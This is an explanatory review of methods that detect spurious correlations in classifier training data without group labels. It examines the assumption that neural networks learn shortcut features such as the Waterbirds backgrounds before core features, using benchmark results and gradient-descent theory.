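# Detecting spurious correlations without annotations: the assumption that shortcuts are learned first

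## What do detectors of spurious correlations look for, and what do they assume?

A spurious correlation is an association in the training data between the label and some part of the input that does not define the label. A classifier that relies on it can score highly on data resembling its training set but fail where the association no longer holds. In *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024) describe networks that were meant to recognise pneumonia in chest X-rays but relied on metal tokens in the scans from different hospitals instead of signs of the disease. They also note that researchers have studied the problem under names including shortcuts, dataset bias and group robustness.

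A detector of spurious correlations searches the training set for examples on which the correlation misleads. Many detectors do this without labels for the misleading feature. Most of these assume that a neural network learns the spurious correlation, or shortcut, first.

### The Waterbirds example

The usual test case is Waterbirds, a collection of composite photographs from Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They cut birds out of one photo collection and pasted them onto backgrounds from another. The classifier has to tell waterbirds (seabirds and waterfowl) from landbirds (all the rest). In the training set 95% of the waterbirds sit in front of an ocean or a lake, and 95% of the landbirds in front of a forest. Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, lists the counts that result:

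| Group | Training images | Does the background agree with the bird? | Background-only classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | yes (majority) | right |
| Landbird on water | 184 | no (minority) | wrong |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | no (minority) | wrong |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | yes (majority) | right |

In Waterbirds, the bird is the core feature, the part of the input that defines the label. The background is the spurious feature, or shortcut, because it correlates with the label in the training data but does not define it. A group is the set of all examples with the same label and the same spurious feature, so Waterbirds has four groups. An example is in the majority if its spurious feature agrees with its label, and in the minority otherwise. The majority fraction, α, is the share of training examples in the majority, which for Waterbirds is 4,555 out of 4,795,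 or 0.95.

A classifier could ignore the bird and answer "waterbird" whenever the background shows water. It would be right on 95% of the training images and wrong on the other 240, which are exactly the minority examples. Although it would be a poor classifier, its training errors would identify every image with a misleading background, and no others, without any background labels. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, describe the same pattern in their artificial data, where a predictor that outputs only the spurious feature has accuracy 1 on the majority and 0 on the minority. Real networks only approximate this. Some Waterbirds backgrounds show both land and water, so even a network that used only the background would misclassify a few of them.

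Ordinary training does not aim at such a classifier, but it has little reason to avoid one. The standard procedure, empirical risk minimization (ERM), looks for the model f that minimizes the average loss over all n training examples,

(1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ),

where the loss ℓ grows as the prediction for input xᵢ gets further from its label yᵢ. The 240 minority images make up a twentieth of that average. For this reason researchers also report worst-group accuracy, the test accuracy on whichever group the model handles worst. The background-only classifier scores 0% on it. Sagawa and colleagues trained a standard image network on Waterbirds with ERM and got 97.3% average test accuracy but 60.0% in the worst group. That second number moves a good deal with tuning: Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, report 72.6% for ERM after choosing its settings by worst-group accuracy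 on held-out images.

### Scoring a detector

The task of guessing which training examples are minority examples, without labels for the spurious feature, goes by the name of group inference, as in Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias*. To grade a guess, researchers take a dataset whose groups they do know, hide the group labels from the detector, and compare. Write F for the set of examples that the detector flags and M for the true minority. Then

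- precision = |F ∩ M| / |F|, the share of flagged examples that are minority;
- recall = |F ∩ M| / |M|, the share of minority examples that the detector flags;
- Jaccard score = |F ∩ M| / |F ∪ M|, the overlap of the two sets divided by their union.

The background-only classifier has a precision, recall and Jaccard score of 1. A detector that flags every image in Waterbirds also has a recall of 1, but its precision and Jaccard score are both 0.05. Kumar's detector blurs each image and checks whether the network's prediction changes. It flagged 462 images, of which 169 were minority examples, for a precision of 0.366 and a recall of 0.704. The union of flagged and minority images contains 462 + 240 − 169 = 533 images, so the Jaccard score is about 0.32.

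Which measure matters depends on how the list of flagged examples is used. Most methods give those examples more weight in a second round of training, and Kumar argues that recall then matters more than precision, because extra weight on a majority image does little damage, while a missed minority image gets no extra weight. That is plausible, though Kumar tested it on one dataset with one training run. *Complexity Matters* (Qiu, Kuang and Goel, 2024) grades detectors by the Jaccard score, which penalizes both false flags and misses.

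### The other standard datasets

Five more datasets recur in this literature.

CelebA's training set has 162,770 photographs of celebrities' faces. The label is whether the person's hair is blond, the spurious feature is gender, and the smallest group is blond men, with 1,387 photographs.

Colored MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits with added colour, has two versions. The original, from *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019), has two classes (digits 0–4 and 5–9) and two colours (red and green), and the colour predicts the label better than the digit does. *Learning from Failure* (Nam, Cha and colleagues, 2020) and many later papers use a ten-class version, in which each digit is its own class and mostly appears in its own colour.

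The task in MultiNLI is to decide whether the second of two sentences follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The spurious feature is a negation word, such as "never", in the second sentence, which often accompanies contradiction.

In CivilComments, the task is to classify online comments as toxic or non-toxic, and the spurious feature is the mention of a demographic identity, such as a religion or race.

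The Domino images, which stack one picture on top of another, come from *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020). Its images have a handwritten 0 above a car for one class and a handwritten 1 above a truck for the other. Each half predicts the label perfectly, so α is 1 and there is no minority for a detector to find. Qiu and colleagues lower α so that the digit sometimes appears with the other class's vehicle.

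### Why nobody simply labels the shortcut

The problem is much easier with group labels. Sagawa and colleagues used them to directly minimize the worst group's loss, and with early stopping this raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 6.7% to 86.0%. Correction methods still rely heavily on group labels, and all but one of those compared in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) require them.

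Part of the difficulty is the cost of annotation. For CivilComments, someone has to read each comment and mark every identity it mentions, as Liu and colleagues point out. *ShortcutProbe* (2025) adds that the work often takes domain knowledge as well as labour. Annotating medical scans, for example, may require a radiologist, whose time is expensive, because a crowd worker may not know what to look for.

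The deeper difficulty is that a shortcut can't be labelled until someone knows what it is. Nam and colleagues note that it took a careful study with specially synthesized images to discover that networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, rely on texture more than shape. Before that study, nobody could have told an annotator to label texture. This problem doesn't arise in Waterbirds, because its makers chose every background and so already had the labels. A detector that works without group labels is most useful when nobody yet knows the shortcut, a situation Waterbirds cannot reproduce.

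### The chain of reasoning

Detectors that work without labels mostly rest on an argument of the following form.

1. The shortcut is a simpler function of the input than the core feature.
2. Gradient descent, the step-by-step procedure that trains the network, fits simple patterns before complex ones, so the network learns the shortcut earlier.
3. Early in training, therefore, there is a point at which the model relies on the shortcut much more than on the core feature.
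4. At that point the model gets majority examples right and minority examples wrong, so its errors mark the minority.

The reference model is the model that someone stops training and inspects at that point, and it stands in for the background-only classifier. The tendency of models to learn simpler patterns earlier is called simplicity bias.

The argument works well on Waterbirds. Sagawa and colleagues stopped one ERM model after one epoch (one pass through the training data). It classified 86.2% of the training images correctly overall but only 7.1% in its worst group, which is close to how a classifier that used only the background would perform. Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, fed a network the bird and the background separately at intervals during training. For landbirds on land, the network's score for the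 correct class rose much sooner when it was given only the background than when it was given only the bird.

The argument makes two different assumptions, which authors often treat as one. The simplicity assumption is that the shortcut is, by some stated measure, a simpler function of the input than the core feature. For their synthetic data, Shah and colleagues measure a feature's simplicity by the smallest number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to classify as well as possible from that feature alone. The early-learning assumption, the third step of the argument, is that at some point early in training the model relies mainly on the shortcut. Because this assumption is about a training run, whether it holds can depend on the network, the optimizer and α as well as on the two features. LaBonte and Muthukumar list faster learning and simpler representation as separate premises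 of separate methods, and call such premises "tenuous".

A detector that uses early errors only needs the network to learn the shortcut first, even if the reason has nothing to do with simplicity. But without group labels, nobody can check whether the reference model relies on the shortcut, so the belief that it does has to rest on the shortcut's simplicity.

### How each link can fail

The shortcut may not be simpler than the core feature. Nam and colleagues tested this by swapping the roles of digit and colour in Colored MNIST, with α at 0.99. When the network had to name the digit and colour was the shortcut, accuracy on test images without the correlation was 50.3%, against 96.4% for a network trained on uncorrelated data. When it had to name the colour and the digit was the shortcut, the two figures were 99.97% and 100%. In this second case, the losses on majority and minority examples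 were almost indistinguishable throughout training, so a detector could not have used them to tell the groups apart, but the shortcut also did almost no harm to accuracy. Nam and colleagues conclude that a spurious correlation does harm only when the shortcut is easier to learn than the core feature.

If that were true in general, the simplicity assumption would carry little risk, since it would fail only where failure did not matter. The swap is weak evidence for such a broad claim, because colour and digit differ so much in difficulty. Qiu and colleagues varied this difference using artificial features whose complexity they could set, and found that even a shortcut almost as complex as the core feature considerably slowed learning of the core feature. Some shortcuts may therefore do harm without ever being learned clearly ahead of the core feature.

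A network can also fail to learn a shortcut first even when the shortcut is simpler than the core feature. In some of the data that Qiu and colleagues built, both features have a layered structure in which learning the easy parts helps with the harder ones. The network learned the simpler shortcut and the core feature at the same time. On such data, and on a harder version of the Domino images, two well-known detectors had Jaccard scores below 0.5.

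The majority fraction, α, matters here too. Fazla and Hashemi derive a condition for the shortcut to lead at the start of training in a simplified model of a network: βₛ(2α − 1) > β_c, where βₛ and β_c are the strengths of the spurious and the core feature. They deliberately leave "strength" without a strict definition, so it should not be equated with simplicity. At α = 0.95 the shortcut must be more than about 1.1 times as strong as the core feature, and at α = 0.6 more than five times as strong.

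Early reliance on a shortcut does not prove that the shortcut is simple. In the two-class Colored MNIST, the best possible classifier that uses only the digit reaches 75% accuracy, and colour predicts the label better than that. Any method that minimizes training error therefore benefits from using colour, however simple or complex that feature is.

Even if the network learns the shortcut first, the person inspecting it may do so at the wrong time. When Sagawa and colleagues trained an ERM model to convergence on Waterbirds, it fitted every training image, including those from the minority groups, so there were no training errors to list. Its worst-group accuracy on test images was still only 60.0%. Liu and colleagues, who take their error list from a partly trained network, got good results on Waterbirds when they stopped training between 40 and 60 epochs and worse results outside that range.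 One epoch was enough in the run by Sagawa and colleagues described above, so the right time to stop evidently depends on more than the dataset.

The last step, treating the reference model's errors as minority examples, can fail even when the model relies on the shortcut, because models make mistakes for other reasons too. Likely sources of such mistakes include mislabelled examples, since networks tend to fit random labels late, and rare classes. In the Waterbirds error list of Liu and colleagues, waterbirds on land appeared 15.9 times as often as in the training set and landbirds on water 7 times as often, as the argument predicts. But waterbirds on water, a majority group, were also over-represented, by a factor of 2.4, and because that group is large it must have filled about half the list. In CelebA, blond women, a majority group, appeared at 5.4 times their normal rate, while women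 with other hair colours, who count as a minority, appeared at a hundredth of theirs. In CivilComments, toxic comments appeared at about 8.5 times their normal rate whichever identity they mentioned. The list contained almost none of the non-toxic comments that mention an identity, although the shortcut misleads on these comments.

Liu and colleagues suspect that the stray examples are on the list because of class imbalance, since only 23% of the Waterbirds training images show waterbirds and only 15% of the CelebA images show blond hair. When they removed the waterbirds on water from the list before the second round of training, worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 80.7%. A method can thus raise worst-group accuracy even when about half the examples on its list are not from the minority.

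## How are simplicity and learning speed measured, and is the shortcut usually ahead?

Researchers have not agreed on how to measure whether a shortcut is simpler than the core feature. Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues note in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* that the literature has no canonical definition of easy and difficult features. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that even the word "feature" lacks a general and rigorous definition. They say this is why earlier demonstrations of simplicity bias used partly artificial images, in which features are easier to define.

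### Measures that use only the data

Shah and colleagues measure a feature's complexity by the number of linear pieces in the decision boundary. In their artificial data, each feature is a single number. For a linear feature, one class lies between −1 and −0.1 and the other between 0.1 and 1, so a single threshold separates them. For a k-slab feature, the classes alternate along the line in k bands, so a classifier needs k − 1 pieces to separate them. A 7-slab feature is therefore more complex than a linear one, because it needs six pieces instead of one.

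Theoretical work often uses noise to measure simplicity instead. Qiu and colleagues describe several papers that reduce each feature to a single bit and judge its simplicity by the amount or variance of the noise added to it. This keeps the mathematics manageable, but both features are then linear, so they can differ only in how clearly they show up in the input.

Qiu and colleagues use Boolean functions, which take a string of +1s and −1s and return +1 or −1. They measure a function's complexity partly by its degree. A parity function of degree d multiplies d entries of the string. A staircase function of degree d computes x₁ + x₁x₂ + … + x₁x₂⋯x_d and returns the sign of the total. A network can learn a staircase function one term at a time, starting from x₁, but knowing all but one of the d entries in a parity function doesn't help predict its value.

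### Measures that depend on the network

The most direct measure is the time a network takes to learn a feature, since the early-learning assumption is about time. Qiu and colleagues count the epochs until the network's answers reach a correlation of 0.95 with the core feature, both with and without a spurious correlation in the data. But a time measured on one feature alone can be misleading, because a shortcut in the same data slows the learning of the core feature.

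In *Beyond Distribution Shift*, Murali, Puli and colleagues (2023) measure the layer at which a network's prediction settles. An image passes through the layers in turn, each of which converts it into a new list of numbers. At every layer, Murali and colleagues classify the image by a vote among the training images whose numbers are closest to its own. The prediction depth is the earliest layer after which the result of the vote no longer changes. The mean depth is 2.2 for telling handwritten 0s from 1s, and 6.8 for telling photographs of aeroplanes from photographs of cars. They use depth as a stand-in for how early a network learns a feature, based on earlier findings that the first layers pick up easy features and that networks learn these features early.

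Prediction depth depends on the network as well as the dataset. Murali and colleagues describe a task of telling even digits from odd ones, in which every even digit has a white patch in the bottom left corner and every odd digit has one in the bottom right. An ordinary fully connected network learns to use the patch's position. A Deep Sets network can't, because it processes pieces of the image separately and discards their positions. The patch therefore harms only the first network. Counting linear pieces can't reveal this difference, since the count is the same for both networks.

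In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) feed images to an untrained network with random weights and fit a linear classifier to its internal activations. The more accurately this classifier recovers a feature, the easier they expect the feature to be for the network.

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, separate two properties that are easily confused. Predictivity is the probability that a feature on its own gives the right label. For a two-valued shortcut such as the Waterbirds background, it equals α. Availability covers whatever makes a network use a feature more than its predictivity would justify. They raise availability in their artificial data in two ways: by amplifying a feature, so that it takes up more of the input or varies over a wider range, and by passing the competing feature through extra nonlinear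 layers, so that it becomes harder to recover. They then compute

shortcut bias = reliance of the network − reliance of the best possible classifier,

where reliance is how closely the decisions follow the shortcut minus how closely they follow the core feature. Subtracting the second term matters because the best possible classifier also makes some use of a shortcut when the two features are correlated.

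Most of these measures need labels for the shortcut, so researchers can apply them to a benchmark but not to a dataset whose shortcut nobody has identified. Prediction depth is an exception because it uses only class labels.

### When two measures disagree

One experiment by Shah and colleagues uses two features whose order of simplicity depends on the measure. The first is a linear feature with noise. A tenth of the examples fall in the gap between the classes, where the feature carries no information, so a classifier that uses it alone can reach at most 95% accuracy. The second is a 7-slab feature with no noise, which allows 100% accuracy. The linear feature is simpler by the number of linear pieces (one against six), but the 7-slab feature is simpler by the amount of noise.

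Shah and colleagues found that networks relied on the feature with fewer linear pieces, even though it was noisier. They trained fully connected networks of six sizes on data with one noisy linear feature and many 7-slab features. All six reached about 95% test accuracy, but shuffling the linear feature between examples reduced accuracy to 50%, the level of guessing. The networks had enough data and capacity to do better, since they reached 100% once the noisy feature was removed. This result counts against noise as a general measure of simplicity, though the theories that use noise compare only linear features.

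A function of lower degree can also take longer to learn than one of higher degree. According to Qiu and colleagues, the computation needed to learn a function grows exponentially with degree for parity functions, but only polynomially for staircase functions. For a large enough d, a parity function of degree d must then take longer to learn than a staircase function of degree d + 1. A detector based on early errors depends on learning time, so it may fail even when the shortcut has a low degree.

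### The founding experiments

The best-known evidence that networks prefer simple features comes from the Domino images of Shah and colleagues, which pair a digit with a vehicle. They trained four standard image networks on 50,000 of these images, then tested which half the networks used by randomizing one half at a time to break its link with the label. Randomizing the digits reduced the networks to guessing, while randomizing the vehicles had no effect, even on the networks' confidence. Yet one of the four networks reached 95.4% accuracy on the vehicles when there were no digits. Shah and colleagues also found, in artificial data, that a single linear feature was enough to make a network ignore 249 more complex ones.

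Hermann and Lampinen asked the same question about colour, shape and texture. They generated 100,000 images from ten shapes, ten textures and ten colours, and trained two kinds of image network on images where two of the features each predicted the label perfectly. The networks kept colour over shape, and shape over texture. This matched the order in the untrained networks, where linear classifiers had recovered colour best, then shape, then texture. In some layers, training made the losing feature harder to recover than it had been before.

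For networks trained on ImageNet, the order of shape and texture is reversed. Whether texture is easier than shape must therefore depend on the images, and perhaps on how large and distinct the textures are, so a ranking found on one dataset may not hold for another.

A second experiment by Hermann and Lampinen tested whether a network would prefer an easy feature to a more reliable hard one. Half of each 32-bit input carried the easy feature, which a single linear layer can extract, and the other half carried the hard feature, which takes several layers. The hard feature agreed with the label 90% of the time, but the network preferred the easy feature even when the easy feature agreed only 80% of the time. The training set had just 256 examples, which may have contributed to this result, since hard features usually take more examples to learn.

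Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues later studied this trade-off more systematically. When two features were equally predictive, their networks relied more on the more available one. When the shortcut was amplified enough, the networks relied on it more than on the core feature, even though it was less predictive. This bias toward available features was larger in deeper networks and almost absent in linear ones.

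Murali and colleagues provide the cleanest test of whether relative difficulty determines which feature a network relies on, because they kept the core feature fixed and changed only the shortcut. Like Shah and colleagues, they made each image by placing one picture above another. They trained a network on these images and then blanked out the shortcut half. Accuracy should then stay high if the network had relied on the core feature and fall to 50% if it had relied on the shortcut.

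| Shortcut (mean prediction depth) | Core feature (mean prediction depth) | Accuracy without the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Aeroplane or car (6.8) | Coat or dress (3.9) | 98.95% |
| Digit 0 or 1 (2.2) | Coat or dress (3.9) | 50.75% |
| Aeroplane or car (6.8) | Japanese characters (5.0) | 98.30% |
| Digit 0 or 1 (2.2) | Japanese characters (5.0) | 50.48% |
| Aeroplane or car (6.8) | Digit 0 or 1 (2.2) | 99.5% |
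| Japanese characters, one class marked with a white patch (1.1) | Digit 0 or 1 (2.2) | 68.78% |

In the first five rows, the network almost exclusively used whichever half had the lower prediction depth. The last row is less clear because the runs behind its average varied widely, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. That pair also has the smallest difference in depth, which is consistent with the suspicion that the preference becomes unreliable when the two features are close in difficulty, but one pair is too little evidence to conclude this.

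The experiments with stacked pictures, and the one with colours, shapes and textures, show that a network tends to end up using the easier feature. But a detector depends on which feature the network uses first, on data where the two sometimes disagree. These experiments don't show that, because they examined networks after training and set α to 1, which left no minority examples.

### Is the shortcut ahead on real images?

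Fazla and Hashemi measured timing directly on Waterbirds. The network's logits, the raw scores it gives each class before converting them to probabilities, converged much faster for the background alone than for the bird alone. The early-learning assumption predicts this pattern, but the evidence covers only landbirds on land, the largest of the four groups. Fazla and Hashemi also show the curves without giving convergence times, so the size of the lead is hard to judge.

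A forest is not obviously simpler than a duck by any count of linear pieces, so it is unclear why a network would learn the background first. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues suspect that size is part of the reason, because the background fills most of the picture. They tested this with images of a circle and a square, in which each shape's colour carried one of two features. When the shape carrying the shortcut was larger, the network favoured the shortcut, even if it was the less predictive feature.

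They then turned to Waterbirds, where they held the bird's predictivity at 0.99 and varied the background's. As the background became more predictive, accuracy on birds in front of the wrong background fell much further than it would have for the best possible classifier. They conclude that the background is more available than the bird. This result alone would make the conclusion nearly circular, since availability is defined as whatever explains such excess use. But they also found that making the bird larger, removing patches of the background, or removing the background's colour each raised accuracy on birds in front of the wrong background. The background's advantage on Waterbirds therefore depends at least partly on how much of the image it covers and how colourful it is.

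Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, instead measured availability with the neural tangent kernel, a mathematical description of training that can be used to identify the patterns a network will learn fastest. On image datasets including Waterbirds and CelebA, the shortcut was less predictive of the label than the core feature but matched the fast patterns more closely. On CelebA, these patterns depended more on the edges of the face or the background than on the hair that defines the label. Lim and colleagues also found that the fast patterns keep a larger influence on the output after training, so learning the core feature does not by itself remove the shortcut's lead.

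There is less evidence from data that was not built to contain a shortcut. Murali and colleagues studied a network trained to recognise a collapsed lung in chest X-rays. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain, a tube that is visible in many of the patients' X-rays. The network's AUC, the probability that it scores a random patient above a random healthy person, was 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.74 for those without. Mean prediction depth was 53 on data where all the patients had drains and 75 on data where none did.

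Many predictions had also settled in two early layers after one epoch, and their number stayed nearly constant for the rest of training. Heat maps of the image regions those layers used highlighted drains and other irrelevant marks. Murali and colleagues argue that predictions that settle so early should arouse suspicion, since the task is difficult even for radiologists. The argument is weaker for a task that might be easy, because an early prediction could then just as well come from the core feature.

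### Are the benchmarks representative?

Most of the evidence above comes from a handful of datasets, and Qiu and colleagues argue that these favour the assumption. They find that the popular benchmarks pair a hard core feature with a much easier shortcut. On Waterbirds, Colored MNIST and the standard Domino images, the network's reliance on the shortcut rises quickly early in training, and its reliance on the core feature rises later. The same happens with their parity functions when the shortcut has degree 4 and the core feature degree 10. Detectors do well on such data because there is a long period in which the network has learned the shortcut but not the core feature.

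Selection probably explains some of this. A dataset becomes a benchmark for spurious correlations when ordinary training clearly fails on it, which is more likely when the shortcut is easy. Datasets where the two features differ less are less likely to be noticed, even if they are more common in practice. Nobody has a random sample of spurious correlations from which to estimate how often the shortcut is far ahead.

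Text datasets look different. Qiu and colleagues plotted training on MultiNLI and CivilComments and found varied patterns that they think researchers do not yet fully understand. One difficulty is that the shortcut in these datasets is hard to separate from the feature the network is meant to learn. Removing "never" from a sentence removes the shortcut but may also reverse the sentence's meaning, and with it the correct label. Because the same word belongs to both features, it is unclear what learning the shortcut first would mean. The labels are also sometimes ambiguous even to human readers. Qiu and colleagues doubt that such datasets are suitable for studying spurious correlations. For someone who wants to use a detector, though, they may be suitable because real data will often be this untidy.

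Optimizer settings can also affect which feature a network uses. Barsbey and colleagues varied the learning rate, which sets how far each step of gradient descent moves the weights, for several kinds of network on artificial data and on images such as Colored MNIST. Networks trained with a high learning rate generally made more use of the core feature and did better on test data without the spurious correlation. In one experiment, they trained networks on parity functions and tracked how much the predictions depended on the core and spurious parts of the input throughout training. The balance differed between low and high learning rates. Whether a reference model relies on the shortcut can therefore depend on a setting that researchers often choose for other reasons.

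### Networks often learn the core feature anyway

A network that relies on the shortcut may still have learned the core feature. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022) tested this by refitting only the last layer of trained networks, using held-out images with equal numbers from each group, where the spurious correlation no longer holds. On Waterbirds, this raised the worst-group accuracy of an ERM network from 68.8% to 91.1%. A network trained with group labels to minimize the worst group's loss went from 90.6% to 90%. Refitting the last layer can only change how much weight the network gives to what the earlier layers already represent, so the ERM network must have represented the birds about as well as the other network did, but given them too little weight.

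Qiu and colleagues later studied how the two features coexist in a network. They refitted the last layer of a Waterbirds network twice, once to predict the bird and once to predict the background. In total, 135 neurons received substantial weight for the bird and 72 for the background, with only 6 in common. In their parity data, refitting on balanced groups worked mainly by cutting the weight of the neurons that carry the shortcut. The average weight of those neurons fell from 0.97 to 0.01, while the average for the neurons that carry the core feature fell from 1.53 to 0.57.

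These results are compatible with the early-learning assumption, which concerns what the network's output relies on. A detector uses only the output, so it can still work if the earlier layers represent the bird but this has little influence on the answer. However, the results undermine the idea that the network does not represent the core feature until late in training.

Pretraining makes that picture even less accurate. Most work on Waterbirds starts from a network already trained on ImageNet. Izmailov and colleagues took such a network and fitted only its last layer on balanced groups from Waterbirds. Worst-group accuracy was 88.2%, compared with 92.9% when they first trained the whole network on Waterbirds. For a larger network pretrained on a bigger version of ImageNet, which has many of the Waterbirds species among its classes, the figures were 94% and 94.3%. A pretrained network thus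 has little left to learn about birds, and training on Waterbirds mostly determines how much weight it gives to features it already has. CelebA leaves more to learn, but even a network that had never been trained on that dataset reached 88.3%, compared with 92.2% for the best one that had.

If a network already represents the core feature when training starts, the shortcut may not be learned first. Qiu and colleagues compared pretrained and randomly initialized networks on the Domino images. The pretrained ones relied little on the shortcut at any point in training, across shortcuts of different complexity and values of α. A reference model may then never make the errors that a detector relies on. But pretraining does not reliably remove the early preference for a shortcut. On Waterbirds, the one-epoch model of Sagawa and colleagues also started from a pretrained network, yet it failed on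 nearly all of its worst group. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues likewise found that pretrained networks still respond to changes in the background.

The type of network seems to matter less than its pretraining. Earlier work suggested that vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, resist spurious correlations better than convolutional networks, which scan it with small filters. Izmailov and colleagues trained 78 models on Waterbirds and found no qualitative difference between the two types. A large convolutional network reached 88.9% worst-group accuracy without refitting, close to the 89.3% that the earlier work reported for a transformer. Both figures were measured at the end of training, so they don't show which feature a vision transformer uses first.

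## Why would gradient descent learn the shortcut first?

Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to how much a small change in that weight would reduce the average loss. At the start of training, a feature therefore gains influence quickly if it has a large effect on the output and usually indicates the right label. The core feature always indicates the right label, but the shortcut does so only on majority examples. The shortcut can therefore gain influence faster only if its effect on the output is large enough to make up for being less reliable. Several theoretical papers derive how large that effect has to be, for networks and data simple enough to allow proofs.

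### The strength condition

The simplest result is the condition already mentioned, βₛ(2α − 1) > β_c, from Fazla and Hashemi. In their model, every example has a label and a spurious feature, each +1 or −1, and the two are equal on majority examples. The network's output is the sum of a core part and a shortcut part, which share no weights. The network is so wide that its neural tangent kernel stays fixed during training. This kernel measures how much a training step on one example changes the output on another, and β_c and βₛ are the sizes of that change in the core part and the shortcut part.

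Before training, the output is zero on average, so every example has equal weight in the gradient. All examples push the core part in the right direction, and it grows at a rate of β_c/2. The majority examples, a share α of the data, push the shortcut part one way, and the remaining 1 − α push it the other way. The difference is 2α − 1, so the shortcut part grows at a rate of βₛ(2α − 1)/2. The condition is that the shortcut part grows faster than the core part. The factor 2α − 1 is 0.9 at α = 0.95 and 0.2 at α = 0.6, which gives the earlier thresholds of about 1.1 (1/0.9) and 5 (1/0.2).

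The condition also determines which examples have a high loss. The margin of an example is the network's output multiplied by the label, so it is positive when the answer is right. With the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−margin)), an example with a margin of zero has a loss of log 2, or about 0.69. On majority examples, both parts of the output raise the margin, so the loss falls below log 2. On minority examples, the shortcut part lowers the margin while the other part raises it. If the shortcut part grows faster, the margin becomes negative and the loss rises above log 2.

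Suppose β_c = 1 and βₛ = 2. At α = 0.95, the majority margin starts to grow at a rate of 0.5 + 0.9 = 1.4, while the minority margin changes at 0.5 − 0.9 = −0.4. The network gets minority examples wrong, so a detector can find them by listing the network's errors. At α = 0.6, the rates are 0.7 and 0.3. Both margins are positive, so there are no errors to list. But the majority margin still grows faster, so a detector that ranked examples by loss could separate the groups even though the network relies more on the core feature. In this model, the difference between the two rates is always βₛ(2α − 1), regardless of the core feature's strength.

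The theorem guarantees that minority losses stay above log 2 for some period after training starts, but it doesn't specify how long. Fazla and Hashemi also derive a formula for how the rates change at the start. It implies that the minority margin's fall begins to slow immediately whenever the strength condition holds.

In a more realistic version of the model, the strengths of the shortcut and the core feature vary between examples. The loss on a minority example then rises at first only if its shortcut is strong enough relative to its core feature, and how strong it must be depends on the whole dataset. The loss on an easily recognised waterbird in front of a faint forest might fall from the first step, and a detector would miss it. Majority examples always move toward the right label in this model, so it predicts missed minority examples but no false flags. Real lists do contain false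 flags, such as the waterbirds on water that made up about half of the Waterbirds list described earlier. The suspected cause is class imbalance, which has no effect in this model because nothing in it pulls predictions toward the more common class.

### Why a simpler function can have a stronger gradient

Fazla and Hashemi take the strengths as given. Qiu and colleagues derive a similar advantage from the complexity of the two features. In their parity data, each input has n entries. The label is the product of c of these entries, and the shortcut is the product of s others, with s smaller than c. The remaining entries are irrelevant.

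A neuron whose weights all start at 1 is active when most entries of the input are +1, so its activity is a majority vote over all n entries. The first gradient on the weight for entry xⱼ depends on how well this vote correlates with the product of the label and xⱼ. If xⱼ is one of the core entries, it cancels from this product, leaving the product of the other c − 1 core entries. A vote over many entries correlates only weakly with a product of a few of them, and the correlation shrinks quickly as the product gets longer. For a product of k entries, the correlation ξₖ has size about n^(−(k−1)/2).

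Qiu and colleagues compare the gradients on useful entries with those on irrelevant ones. Apart from the sign, the gaps are

- (α − ½)(ξₛ₋₁ − ξₛ₊₁) for the shortcut's entries;
- ½(ξ_{c−1} − ξ_{c+1}) for the core feature's entries.

Dividing one by the other gives about (2α − 1) · n^((c−s)/2), up to a constant that does not depend on n. This has the same form as the strength condition, with n^((c−s)/2) in place of the ratio of strengths. The degrees in their parity experiment are 4 and 10, so the ratio grows as n³. For long inputs, the shortcut therefore has the larger gradient even if α is only slightly above one half.

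The advantage depends on the kind of function, not just its degree. A network can begin to learn a staircase function from its first entry alone, however high the degree. In the staircase experiment, the shortcut has degree 7, the core feature has degree 14, and α is 0.9. The formulas of Qiu and colleagues give the shortcut's first entry a correlation of 0.25 with the label and the core feature's first entry a correlation of 0.21. The difference is small, so it is unsurprising that the network learned both features at the same time.

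The gradient gap describes only the first step of training. To show that the network goes on to learn the shortcut, Qiu and colleagues use a theorem about training the two layers one after the other, which is not how people normally train networks.

### How a learned shortcut slows the core feature

A network that has learned only the shortcut, and learned it as well as possible, assigns a probability of α to the class that the shortcut indicates. Its output is log(α/(1 − α)) in the direction of that class. At α = 0.95, the loss is −log 0.95 ≈ 0.05 on a majority example and −log 0.05 ≈ 3.0 on a minority example.

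Qiu and colleagues show that the gradient available for learning the core feature is then 4α(1 − α) times what it would be without the spurious correlation. Each example contributes to the gradient in proportion to the probability the network gives to the wrong class. Majority examples make up a share α of the data, and the network gives the wrong class a probability of 1 − α on each. For minority examples, the share is 1 − α and the probability is α. The total is therefore 2α(1 − α), compared with ½ for a network that has no shortcut to use. Half of the total comes from the minority, however small it is, which helps explain why giving minority examples more weight is so effective.

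The table shows how these quantities change with α.

| α | Strength the shortcut needs relative to the core feature | Majority loss with shortcut only | Minority loss with shortcut only | Core gradient relative to no correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 5.00 | 0.51 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| 0.9 | 1.25 | 0.11 | 2.30 | 0.36 |
| 0.95 | 1.11 | 0.05 | 3.00 | 0.19 |
| 0.99 | 1.02 | 0.01 | 4.61 | 0.04 |

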